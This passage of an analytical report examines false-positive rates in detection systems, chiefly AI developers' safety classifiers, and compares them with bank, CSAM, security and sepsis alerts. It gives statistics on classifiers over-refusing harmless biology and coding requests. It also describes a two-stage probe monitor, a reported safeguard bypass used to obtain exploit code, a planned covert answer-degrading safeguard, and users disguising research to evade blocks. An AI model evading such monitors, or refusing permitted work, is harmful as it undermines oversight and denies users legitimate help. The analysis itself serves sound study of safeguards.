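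Albrecht and Spektor tested the effect on a tiny neural network, not a language model. They trained it to sort numbers into two categories while one category became rare. When about 16% of test items belonged to the rare category, the network recognized only 61% of those and nearly all of the common ones, the opposite of what people do without feedback. This is not surprising, because its training rewarded correct answers, and a system that minimizes errors gains by favoring the common category. The result is better evidence about that kind of training than about how a large language model would review a queue.

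### Criteria that change through grading

Reviewers' standards can also change while prevalence stays the same. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, observed people who graded the outputs of language models and wrote down their criteria. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered some criteria only by grading. The researchers called the resulting changes "criteria drift."

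*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among domain experts, lay users and language models. It questions whether their standards had really changed or people were just reacting to the particular outputs they saw. The difference is important for a misuse team because a reviewer who adds a new kind of attack to the criteria after seeing it has learned something about harm, while one who reacts to a week of unusual cases may return to the old standard the week after.

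This drift can go in either direction. A new criterion may lead reviewers to uphold more flags, or to recognize a harmless pattern and clear it. Trying to stay consistent can also cause errors. Some participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* gave an output a bad grade they did not think it deserved, to match their earlier grades. A misuse reviewer who does the same will repeat an early mistake on similar requests.

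## What AI developers' own records show

Only the developer sees all of a chatbot's live traffic, so outsiders have to rely on what it publishes: research papers, launch announcements, help pages and half-yearly counts of banned accounts. Most of the evidence here concerns Claude because Anthropic has published enough to assemble a dated series.

Nearly all the published rates are flag rates rather than false-positive rates, but they still put bounds on false positives. If a classifier refuses 0.05% of all exchanges and misuse is rare, it can't refuse more than about 0.05% of the harmless ones. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, correct refusals can make up at most 0.01% of all exchanges, so at most a fifth of the refusals are correct.

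### Refusal rates in 2025 and 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the first generation of the classifiers that Anthropic trains from written rules. One classifier checked the user's input, another checked Claude's output as it was generated, and either could stop the exchange. The prototype refused substantially more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues reported that a later version, whose rules covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the same version raised the share of jailbreak attempts that Claude refused from 14% to over 95%.

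Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then described a two-stage system with a refusal rate of 0.05%. It works as follows:

1. A linear probe reads Claude's activations while Claude answers, and scores every exchange.
2. If the score passes a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
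3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% on the probe and 45% on the second classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

The first stage, a probe, can have a high false-positive rate because each false alarm only uses the computing power needed for a second check. Anthropic measured the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the probe would escalate 55,000 and the system would refuse 500, so the second stage clears about 109 of every 110 exchanges it checks. If the probe could refuse exchanges on its own at that threshold, and its flags were independent, about two-thirds of conversations with 20 exchanges would include a refusal.

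The first-stage probe's threshold has to be low because the second classifier never sees the exchanges the probe misses, so it can't catch them.

The two stages also make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them cancels some errors. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores matched the second classifier's less closely than two ordinary classifiers' scores matched each other. Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens in training so that one odd word would not flag a harmless exchange. But the probe reads the activations of one particular model and contributes to every refusal. The design therefore has the same risk that Shire and Kim found in frozen probes, unless Anthropic refits the probe and resets the threshold with each new Claude.

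Anthropic presented the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison supports a much smaller drop, because in it the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic.

| System | Model guarded | Refusal rate on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
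| One classifier that reads input and output together | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with a probe first | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The 0.073% refusal rate comes from a new implementation of the 2025 design, not the system that Sharma and colleagues measured. The new implementation's rules covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones, which should have produced more refusals. The most likely reason for the lower rate is the threshold, which Anthropic set so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a dataset that the academic tests also used. The models and their users had also changed.

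By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third between the older design and the final one. But they rose at the last step, from 0.036% to 0.050%, while the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell. That rise may be a deliberate trade of more refusals for better security, or it may just reflect the difference between Opus and Sonnet users. The security gain is based on only one vulnerability in the last row, compared with five in the row above.

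The live rates in the first three rows were lower than the 0.1% on WildChat, perhaps because WildChat has a larger share of risky conversations than Claude's traffic does. By contrast, Tehabsim and colleagues found that rates rose when they moved thresholds from curated prompts to real ones.

None of these figures can show whether false positives increase over time. Cunningham and colleagues compared the systems by their refusal rates in the first week after deployment, so a classifier that doubled its false positives by the tenth month would have the same entry in the table as one that stayed level. The 0.05% figure also has two definitions. In its announcement, Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Because misuse is so rare, these two rates would be close if most refusals were wrong, but the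 rate on harmless queries would be much lower if most were right.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it had Claude Opus 4.8, then its next most capable model, handle most requests about biology and chemistry instead. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced groups might use Claude for high-risk research and because the new model was much better at real laboratory science. It said it had chosen overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner. Anthropic also widened its cybersecurity classifiers and added one for distillation, the attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

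On average, the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The earlier figure of 0.05% is a share of exchanges and covers fewer subjects, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If every session had 50 exchanges and the flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of exchanges.

Adding classifiers usually produces more false positives, even if each one is as accurate as before. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers at once, each designed to detect a specific type of harm. If four classifiers each wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and never the same ones, together they flag 0.2%.

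The 5% average also hid large differences between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a news article from before the end of June, collects results from organizations that tried to test the new model:

- Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, reported refusals on about 35%.
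- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, give a rough estimate of how often Fable 5's safeguards intercepted exam questions. Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the questions, so the safeguards intercepted at least that many. Exam questions are harmless by any ordinary standard, so this is close to a measured false-positive rate for exams, though not for typical traffic. Under Anthropic's rules at the time, however, many of these flags were correct, because the classifier was supposed to catch nearly all biology.

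Ordinary users had similar experiences. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and the request was downgraded. When the article came out, the same question got a normal answer. Either Anthropic had adjusted the classifier within days, or the score was so close to the threshold that small differences changed the result.

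#### A hidden safeguard becomes visible

Anthropic initially planned a secret safeguard to stop people from using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original plan, under which the safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective on such requests without informing the user, rather than fall back to another model. It could do this by, for example, changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. After a day of protests from researchers, Anthropic announced that it would openly switch these requests to Opus 4.8.

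False positives from a hidden safeguard are almost impossible to count from outside. A student with a harmless question about training a model would get a poor answer and blame the model. After the change to a visible fallback, the same student would see a notice and might complain, so reported false positives could rise even if the classifier flagged the same requests. Competitors could also use the notices to learn which requests to reword, which may push the developer to flag more broadly.

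#### The cybersecurity classifier after the suspension

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5. Amazon researchers had gotten around the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Anthropic then tested the reported technique and concluded that it had exposed only routine defensive work. Several weaker models, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Even so, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the model returned on July 1, Anthropic accepted more false positives on routine coding and debugging as a result. It did not say how large the increase was when it announced the change.

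This is the clearest documented case of false positives rising in a deployed product, and drift did not cause the rise. Government pressure and one report of a borderline bypass changed the balance between misses and false alarms within three weeks.

#### The biology update

In biology, by contrast, fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products, according to the company's own testing. Over several weeks, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It expected the largest improvement in everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, now to Claude Opus 5. If that model was better than the earlier substitute, a false positive was less of a problem for the user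 than in June.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* dates the update to August 6 for the Claude apps and Anthropic's own platform, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow. For a while, the same question could trigger a switch to a fallback model on one platform but not on another.

An 85% drop in fallbacks can have very different effects on precision. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks a day, the new one produces 150, and both catch every request that the new rules still restrict. The first column gives an invented number of such requests.

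| Restricted requests a day | False positives before | False positives after | Share of wrong flags before | Share of wrong flags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 980 | 130 | 98% | 87% |
| 100 | 900 | 50 | 90% | 33% |
| 140 | 860 | 10 | 86% | 7% |

False positives fall by at least 85% in every row. But a biologist's request that triggers a fallback after the update is almost certainly harmless in the first row and almost certainly restricted in the last. Some of the fall could also come from the new classifier missing requests it should flag. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which does not rule out some misses.

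Not all users noticed an improvement. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes someone who joked that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made, and mentions reports from the preceding weeks of harmless requests that stopped sessions mid-task. These anecdotes show that false positives occurred, but not how often.

By September, according to Anthropic's help page, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, along with distillation and frontier model development. Anthropic therefore charges customers for requests that these classifiers block before Claude has written anything, but not for requests that the cybersecurity classifier blocks at that stage. The company must have measured false positives by category to set this rule. The help page does not explain whether the rate is the share of harmless requests flagged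 or the share of flags that are wrong, though the second would make more sense for billing.

Cybersecurity remained the harder subject. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 to expect high fallback rates even on routine security work, although it has begun to let Fable 5.1 users search for vulnerabilities. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the release of Opus 5, reports that that model's cybersecurity classifier triggers less often than Fable 5's.

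Two details on the help page suggest how false positives could increase without a new classifier. First, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document the user never opened can trigger a fallback. If people give Claude more files and connect it to more services, the classifiers will have more text to flag. Second, a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback may set off the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation, so one mistake can be counted several times.

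### Decisions and drift

The dated changes to Fable 5's safeguards all follow from something Anthropic decided.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Effect on flags |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Block most biology and chemistry requests, and widen the cybersecurity margin | Large increase |
| June 10 | Make the safeguard on model development visible | More visible fallbacks |
| July 1 | Add a cybersecurity classifier that blocks the reported bypass | Increase in coding and debugging |
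| August 6 | Rewrite the biology rules and retrain | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| By September | Allow searches for vulnerabilities on Fable 5.1 | Decrease |

The overall flag rate of Anthropic's classifiers did not rise steadily in 2026. It moved in steps, some up and some down, and the biggest steps were far larger than any plausible monthly drift.

But the record is badly suited to detecting drift, because companies announce new classifiers but have no reason to announce that an old one has slowly started to flag more debugging requests. Drift also had little time to develop. Because of the suspension, Fable 5's first biology classifier was in public use for less than six weeks before Anthropic replaced it.

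Drift may also have led to some of the decisions. If more coding sessions had begun to trigger the cybersecurity classifier, users would have complained, and Anthropic might have responded with new rules, which are all the public would have seen.

Access programs can also lower the false-positive rate of a standard classifier that hasn't changed. Through its Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives professionals versions of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. These professionals are especially likely to trigger a biology classifier with harmless questions. If enough of them move to the program, the false-positive rate for everyone else will fall.

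Anthropic now has better data for studying whether its classifiers produce more false positives over time. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find and reduce false positives. In almost all cases, it will then delete the data. The company can therefore compare two classifiers on recent requests, but it can't easily test a new classifier on traffic from a year earlier.

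### Bans and appeals

Anthropic regularly publishes figures on account bans, and these cover a longer period. The first counts appear in *Platform Security* (2025), and later ones appear in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January 2026 and July 2026 editions. The percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
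|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

The share of bans that Anthropic overturned hardly changed over the first three periods. In the first half of 2026, bans rose nearly eightfold, overturned bans rose about 25-fold, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled.

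The share of bans that were wrong can only be estimated within a range. It was at least the share of bans that were overturned, if every overturned ban was a mistake. It was at most the share of appeals that succeeded, if wrongly banned people are at least as likely to appeal as others and the reviewers of appeals recognize every mistake. This gives a range of 0.12% to 3.3% for the second half of 2025 and 0.37% to 10.6% for the first half of 2026. Both limits rose, but the ranges overlap, so the share of wrong bans might not have risen.

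A constant share of wrong bans is hard to reconcile with the appeals, however. If 1% of bans were wrong in both periods, the share of wrongly banned users who won an appeal roughly tripled, from about 12% in late 2025 to 37% in early 2026, while the overall rate of appeals stayed level. More likely, wrong bans became more common, reviewers became more lenient, or both.

The number of wrong bans almost certainly rose. By the same reasoning, there were at most about 47,000 in late 2025 and at least 42,000 in early 2026. The number could have stayed level only if almost everyone wrongly banned in early 2026 appealed and won, but many people probably open a new account or give up instead.

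This doesn't necessarily mean that misuse classifiers got worse, because Anthropic also bans accounts created from unsupported locations and accounts that break its terms of service in other ways. A crackdown on accounts from unsupported countries could greatly increase bans without any misuse flags, and it might wrongly catch travelers or people who use software that hides their location. Some appeals also concern bans from the previous period. The jump in one half-year looks more like a change in enforcement than slow drift, but the totals don't show what changed.

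Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material show how a change of tools can affect such a series. In the first half of 2025, the company found known images by hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a database, and reported 613 pieces of content. In the second half, it also used classifiers, and the number rose to 5,005. For the first half of 2026, it counted 15,079 reports, but 12,614 came from hash-matching and only 2,018 from the classifier that looks for new material. Most of the reports came from a method that is unlikely to produce the kind of false positive a classifier makes. The last figure is also not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Anthropic had switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

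### OpenAI's and Google's figures

OpenAI also uses a two-stage design for biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first stage as a fast classifier that decides whether the content concerns biology. A second classifier, which uses more computing power, then judges that content. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of an attempted jailbreak. A topic filter sends nearly every question a student asks about biology to the second stage. If more students start to use ChatGPT, OpenAI's computing costs will rise, but users will notice only if the second stage also makes more mistakes.

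OpenAI's enforcement does not rely on classifiers alone. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists and human review among its methods. On its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI counts the child-safety reports it made, 126,597 for the first half of 2026, and the government requests for user data it received. These figures don't show how often the company wrongly flagged someone.

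The European Union's Digital Services Act requires broader statistics, but their definitions make it risky to use them to measure errors. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service, and it counts two actions if it removes a piece of content and also closes the account. If OpenAI sent 1,000 warnings one year and 3,000 the next, and actually suspended 500 accounts each year, its reported suspensions would rise from 1,500 to 3,500. OpenAI also cautions that changes to products, policies or methods may make periods hard to compare.

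Google published error rates for its Gemini probes on sets of test prompts, so these rates cannot be combined with Anthropic's rates from live traffic to track changes over time.

### Thirty-five research efforts of uncertain intent

Some flags would have no clear verdict even if the record were complete. For its September 2026 report on biological misuse, which describes the chikungunya grant application, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity and, according to Scripps News, identified about 35 distinct research efforts that raised concern. The five described in detail also include work on bird flu, the group of viruses that causes smallpox and mpox, and venom toxins. The people involved were working scientists who had bypassed regional blocks and tried to disguise the purpose of their research.

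Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm, so by that standard anywhere from none to all of the 35 could be true positives.

A user who hides their location or the details of their work may not intend misuse. Anyone in a blocked region has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they plan to do with it. A scientist whose harmless requests keep triggering a classifier may start to describe the work more vaguely, which looks like evasion. If reviewers treat that vagueness as evidence of misuse, the classifier's earlier false positives help cause later flags that look correct.

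The 35 efforts can't be used to calculate precision or a base rate either. An effort may include thousands of requests, while a fallback rate counts requests or sessions, and the total excludes any misuse that Anthropic failed to notice. If Anthropic reported 70 efforts later, the increase could be due to more dangerous research, better detection or a lower threshold for concern. Closer investigation might not reveal which, because Anthropic expects bad actors to use the benefits of biology as cover for harmful work.

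## What longer-running detection systems show

AI developers have published only a few years of figures on their classifiers, too few to separate drift from deliberate changes. Banks, internet companies, network security teams and hospitals have used automated alerts for longer. Their records rarely contain a false-positive rate, because hardly anyone checks the items that didn't trigger an alert. Most give the number of alerts and, at best, the share that someone found useful. An alert can be correct but not useful, so that share only roughly measures precision (the proportion of alerts that are correct).

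### Bank reports of suspicious transactions

American banks run software that produces alerts when transactions show signs of money laundering. Employees review the alerts, and if a transaction still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Investigators can search these reports.

Banks and other businesses filed fewer than 700,000 suspicious activity reports in 2004. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million for fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. Some of the growth since the 1990s came from new rules that made casinos and money transmitters file too. The recent growth rate differs between counts. FinCEN's totals rose about 2% in the last fiscal year, whereas Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1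 million for calendar 2025, up 8%.

The best figures on how useful alerts are come from the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group. Its *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one. If that share applied to all 640,000 reports, about one alert in 625 would have led to an inquiry.

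This probably understates how many reports were useful, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank. Estimates of usefulness also depend on whether the count starts from investigations or from reports. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax service's criminal investigators involved a main subject who appeared in at least one bank filing, including routine reports of large cash payments. That figure resembles recall. A measure closer to precision is the share of reports that include people under investigation. People under investigation in five FBI programs appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that year, or roughly 0.4% of all filings. The true share is higher because other agencies use the reports too, but a system can contribute to most investigations even if most of its reports contribute to none.

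Nobody can say whether the share of reports that are useful has fallen as the number of filings has grown. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record how they use the reports, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. FinCEN surveyed its users, but only 2% to 10% responded between 2018 and 2022, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024).

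Reports of large cash payments are a simpler case because a fixed rule triggers them. A bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000, a threshold the Treasury set in 1972. According to GAO, adjusting the threshold for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Yearly filings have risen by about 62% since fiscal 2002. Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Inflation pushed more ordinary payments over the unchanged limit, much as harmless traffic can drift toward a classifier's threshold.

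### How fines for misses can make reports less informative

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, offered an economic explanation for excessive reporting. His model works as follows:

1. A bank pays to examine a transfer and receives a signal, high or low, about whether it is money laundering. The signal is sometimes wrong.
2. The bank decides whether to pay the cost of filing a report.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate.
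4. If investigators prove money laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

The bank will therefore report a transfer if

chance of laundering × chance that investigators prove it × fine > cost of a report

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are money laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 90 of the criminal transfers and 990 of the innocent ones. If the bank reports only those 1,080 transfers, 8.3% of its reports are correct. The other 8,920 transfers include ten criminal ones.

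Now suppose a report costs $50 and investigators would prove 5% of unreported laundering. Once the fine exceeds about $892,000, it is cheaper for the bank to report even the transfers with a low signal, so it reports all 10,000 and false positives rise from 990 to 9,900. Only 1% of the reports are correct, the same share as if investigators had picked transfers at random. A very low fine also fails, because if examining a transfer costs $1, the bank won't do it unless the fine is at least about $14,000.

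Higher fines therefore help at first, then do harm. Takáts also concluded that fines should fall as investigators try harder, because the bank responds to the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. In the example, doubling the chance of proof to 10% halves the fine at which the bank begins to report everything, to $446,000. If software instead cuts the cost of a report from $50 to $5, that fine drops to about $89,000.

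This last prediction may soon be tested. Richards, a specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents to increase the number of suspicious activity reports without necessarily improving them.

Takáts's evidence from the United States fits the model but does not prove it. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports that banks and similar institutions filed each year rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. Estimates of the amount of laundering were roughly constant, though nobody can measure it well. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and Takáts called the evidence scattered.

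Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected Italian banks with changes at other Italian banks. They found that inspections led to more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is better evidence than Takáts's national totals, because it compares banks under the same laws and economic conditions. The result is still consistent with his model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure dilutes it. In the Netherlands, the number of reports fell at one stage while their quality improved, possibly because Dutch authorities dealt with banks more cooperatively than American ones did.

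Greg Baer, speaking for the banking industry, told senators that American bank examiners look at the number of alerts and reports because they do not know which reports helped the police (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). The incentive he described would encourage banks to file reports even without the threat of a fine.

Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that a bank would pay for a false positive. The fee could go back to the industry as a whole and still discourage unnecessary reports. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that regulators concentrate on significant or systemic failures (Morrison Foerster, 2026). That would reduce the pressure to report everything, but Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's leaders have expressed a similar policy since at least 2014, and filings kept rising.

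### Reports of child sexual abuse material

When American internet companies become aware of child sexual abuse material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports on to police. Companies find much of this material by hash-matching. Yearly report totals are a poor guide to the number of offenses or false positives. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, and much of the fall came from a change that let companies combine related reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 21.3 million for 2025.

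NCMEC classifies a report as a referral if it contains enough information for police to act on, and otherwise as informational. An informational report may contain a genuine image of abuse that has circulated for years or that nobody can trace, so it isn't necessarily a false positive. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These counts add up to more than the total number of reports it received, so they don't give a reliable percentage for either category. More than 10% of companies' reports contained too little information to show where the offense had taken place.

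Police figures come closer to measuring precision. Irish police told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that they received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%) and considered 409 (10%) actionable, while 471 (11%) turned out not to involve abuse material. The share of wrong reports could be anywhere from 11% to 80%, depending on how many of the unconfirmed reports are counted as wrong.

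According to yearly figures from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the share of NCMEC reports that concerned a crime under German law fell from about 66% of roughly 136,000 in 2022 to about 52% of some 206,000 in 2024. The number of reports without criminal relevance roughly doubled, from about 47,000 to 99,000. This is the clearest sign of falling precision in these systems, though it covers only three years. The police also judge American companies' reports by German law, and a picture that breaks an American rule may be legal in Germany.

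#### The surge in reports linked to AI

Reports linked to generative AI rose much faster than the total. According to NCMEC, there were 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data it had collected to train its models.

The form for these reports has a single checkbox for generative AI. According to Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, a company could check it for a new AI-generated image, a user's attempt to make one, or an old photograph found in training data. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reports that nearly 80% of the AI-linked reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material, although news coverage had treated them as a sign that such material had increased sharply. Most of the surge in reports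 came from Amazon's search of training data. Without Amazon's reports, the total would still have been about 400,000, six times the 2024 figure, so some of the growth had other causes.

Amazon's threshold made the problem worse. The company said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced "a high percentage of false positives." It did not give the percentage. By Elkan's rule, a very low threshold is rational for removing pictures from training data, because removing a harmless picture from a huge collection does almost no harm, while leaving in a picture of abuse could do serious harm. But Amazon also sent the results to NCMEC, which had to process them.

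NCMEC told a senator in a letter quoted by The Washington Times (2026) that none of Amazon's AI reports were actionable in 2025. Even the genuine matches lacked information about who had shared the material or where it came from. Amazon said in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024 and had set up a separate channel so that these reports would not dilute its others. A separate channel helps against the dilution that Takáts described, because police can treat reports from different sources differently, but it does not help if the public sees only the combined total.

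NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack information, and it saw significant improvements in reports from Amazon AI Services in early 2026. Feedback can therefore improve reports within months, at least when one company is responsible for most of the problem and a senator is inquiring into it.

### Security alerts and the meaning of a false alarm

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's network for break-ins. From 2018 to 2022, network sensors at one center produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. In a 2021 survey by the security software company Trend Micro, 51% of 2,303 respondents said their team was overwhelmed by alerts. Specialists call the resulting loss of attention alert fatigue. Axelsson had expected this effect when most alarms are false.

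For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The participants said their tools produced many false positives, which they had to check by hand. The 99% in the title is a practitioner's impression, not a measured rate. When the researchers asked further, most of these alarms turned out to be what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected the activity it was looking for but the activity was legitimate.

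A rule may flag every login from abroad, including one by an employee on vacation. That alert correctly identifies a foreign login, but it is a false positive if the goal is to detect break-ins. Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are attacks, 900 are benign triggers like that login, and 90 are technical errors. Precision is 1% if only attacks count as correct and 91% if benign triggers do too.

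The difference also matters when false positives increase over time. If a company lets more people work from abroad, benign triggers will rise without any increase in technical errors. A better detector of foreign logins would not help, but a list of employees' travel dates might. Anthropic's flag on the chikungunya grant application would likewise be a benign trigger if the applicants wanted only a vaccine.

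This ambiguity may explain some of the disagreement about how much false alarms matter. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed staff at security centers and found disagreements between managers and analysts that could make the centers less effective. As *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) notes, they also argued that false positives did not significantly affect the centers' work. Analysts probably see benign triggers as a serious problem when they have to investigate each new kind, but may not when the triggers are familiar and take seconds to dismiss.

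*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* tested analysts' judgment. Twelve employees of a working security operations center judged whether real alarms from their own network were true security problems. They were right in 83% of cases but could hardly ever give a correct justification. If analysts misjudge 17% of both attacks and harmless alarms, and 1% of alarms are attacks, then only about 5% of the alarms they judge to be attacks will be attacks. The sample is small, and the error rates for attacks and harmless alarms may differ, but the calculation shows how hard it would be to get reliable labels from such a queue.

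These studies report many false alarms at a single point in time. None followed the same detector long enough to show whether its false-positive rate rose.

### A sepsis model before and during COVID-19

Hospitals can often check whether an alert was correct within days, because doctors learn what was wrong with the patient. Epic, an American company that sells medical records software, makes a widely used model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model can alert staff when the risk score passes a threshold.

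*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (about 7%). The results at a threshold of 6 were as follows.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 18% |
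| Recall | 33% |
| False-positive rate | 17% |
| Precision | 12% |
| AUROC | 0.63 |

An alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis (33 ÷ 17). The low precision was thus mostly due to the model's weakness, since sepsis was far more common in these patients than misuse is in chatbot traffic. The model performed much worse in Michigan than the AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic, its developer, had reported. This gap between development and use doesn't show that the model deteriorated in service.

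*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined how often a sepsis model issued alerts in four American health systems when the pandemic changed which patients they treated. In the first weeks of the pandemic, daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

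The share of patients who set off alerts rose partly because hospitals canceled routine operations, and the patients who stayed away were healthier than average. But even if none of those missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to about 14%. The rest of the increase probably came from COVID-19 patients, whose fever and rapid breathing resemble signs of sepsis.

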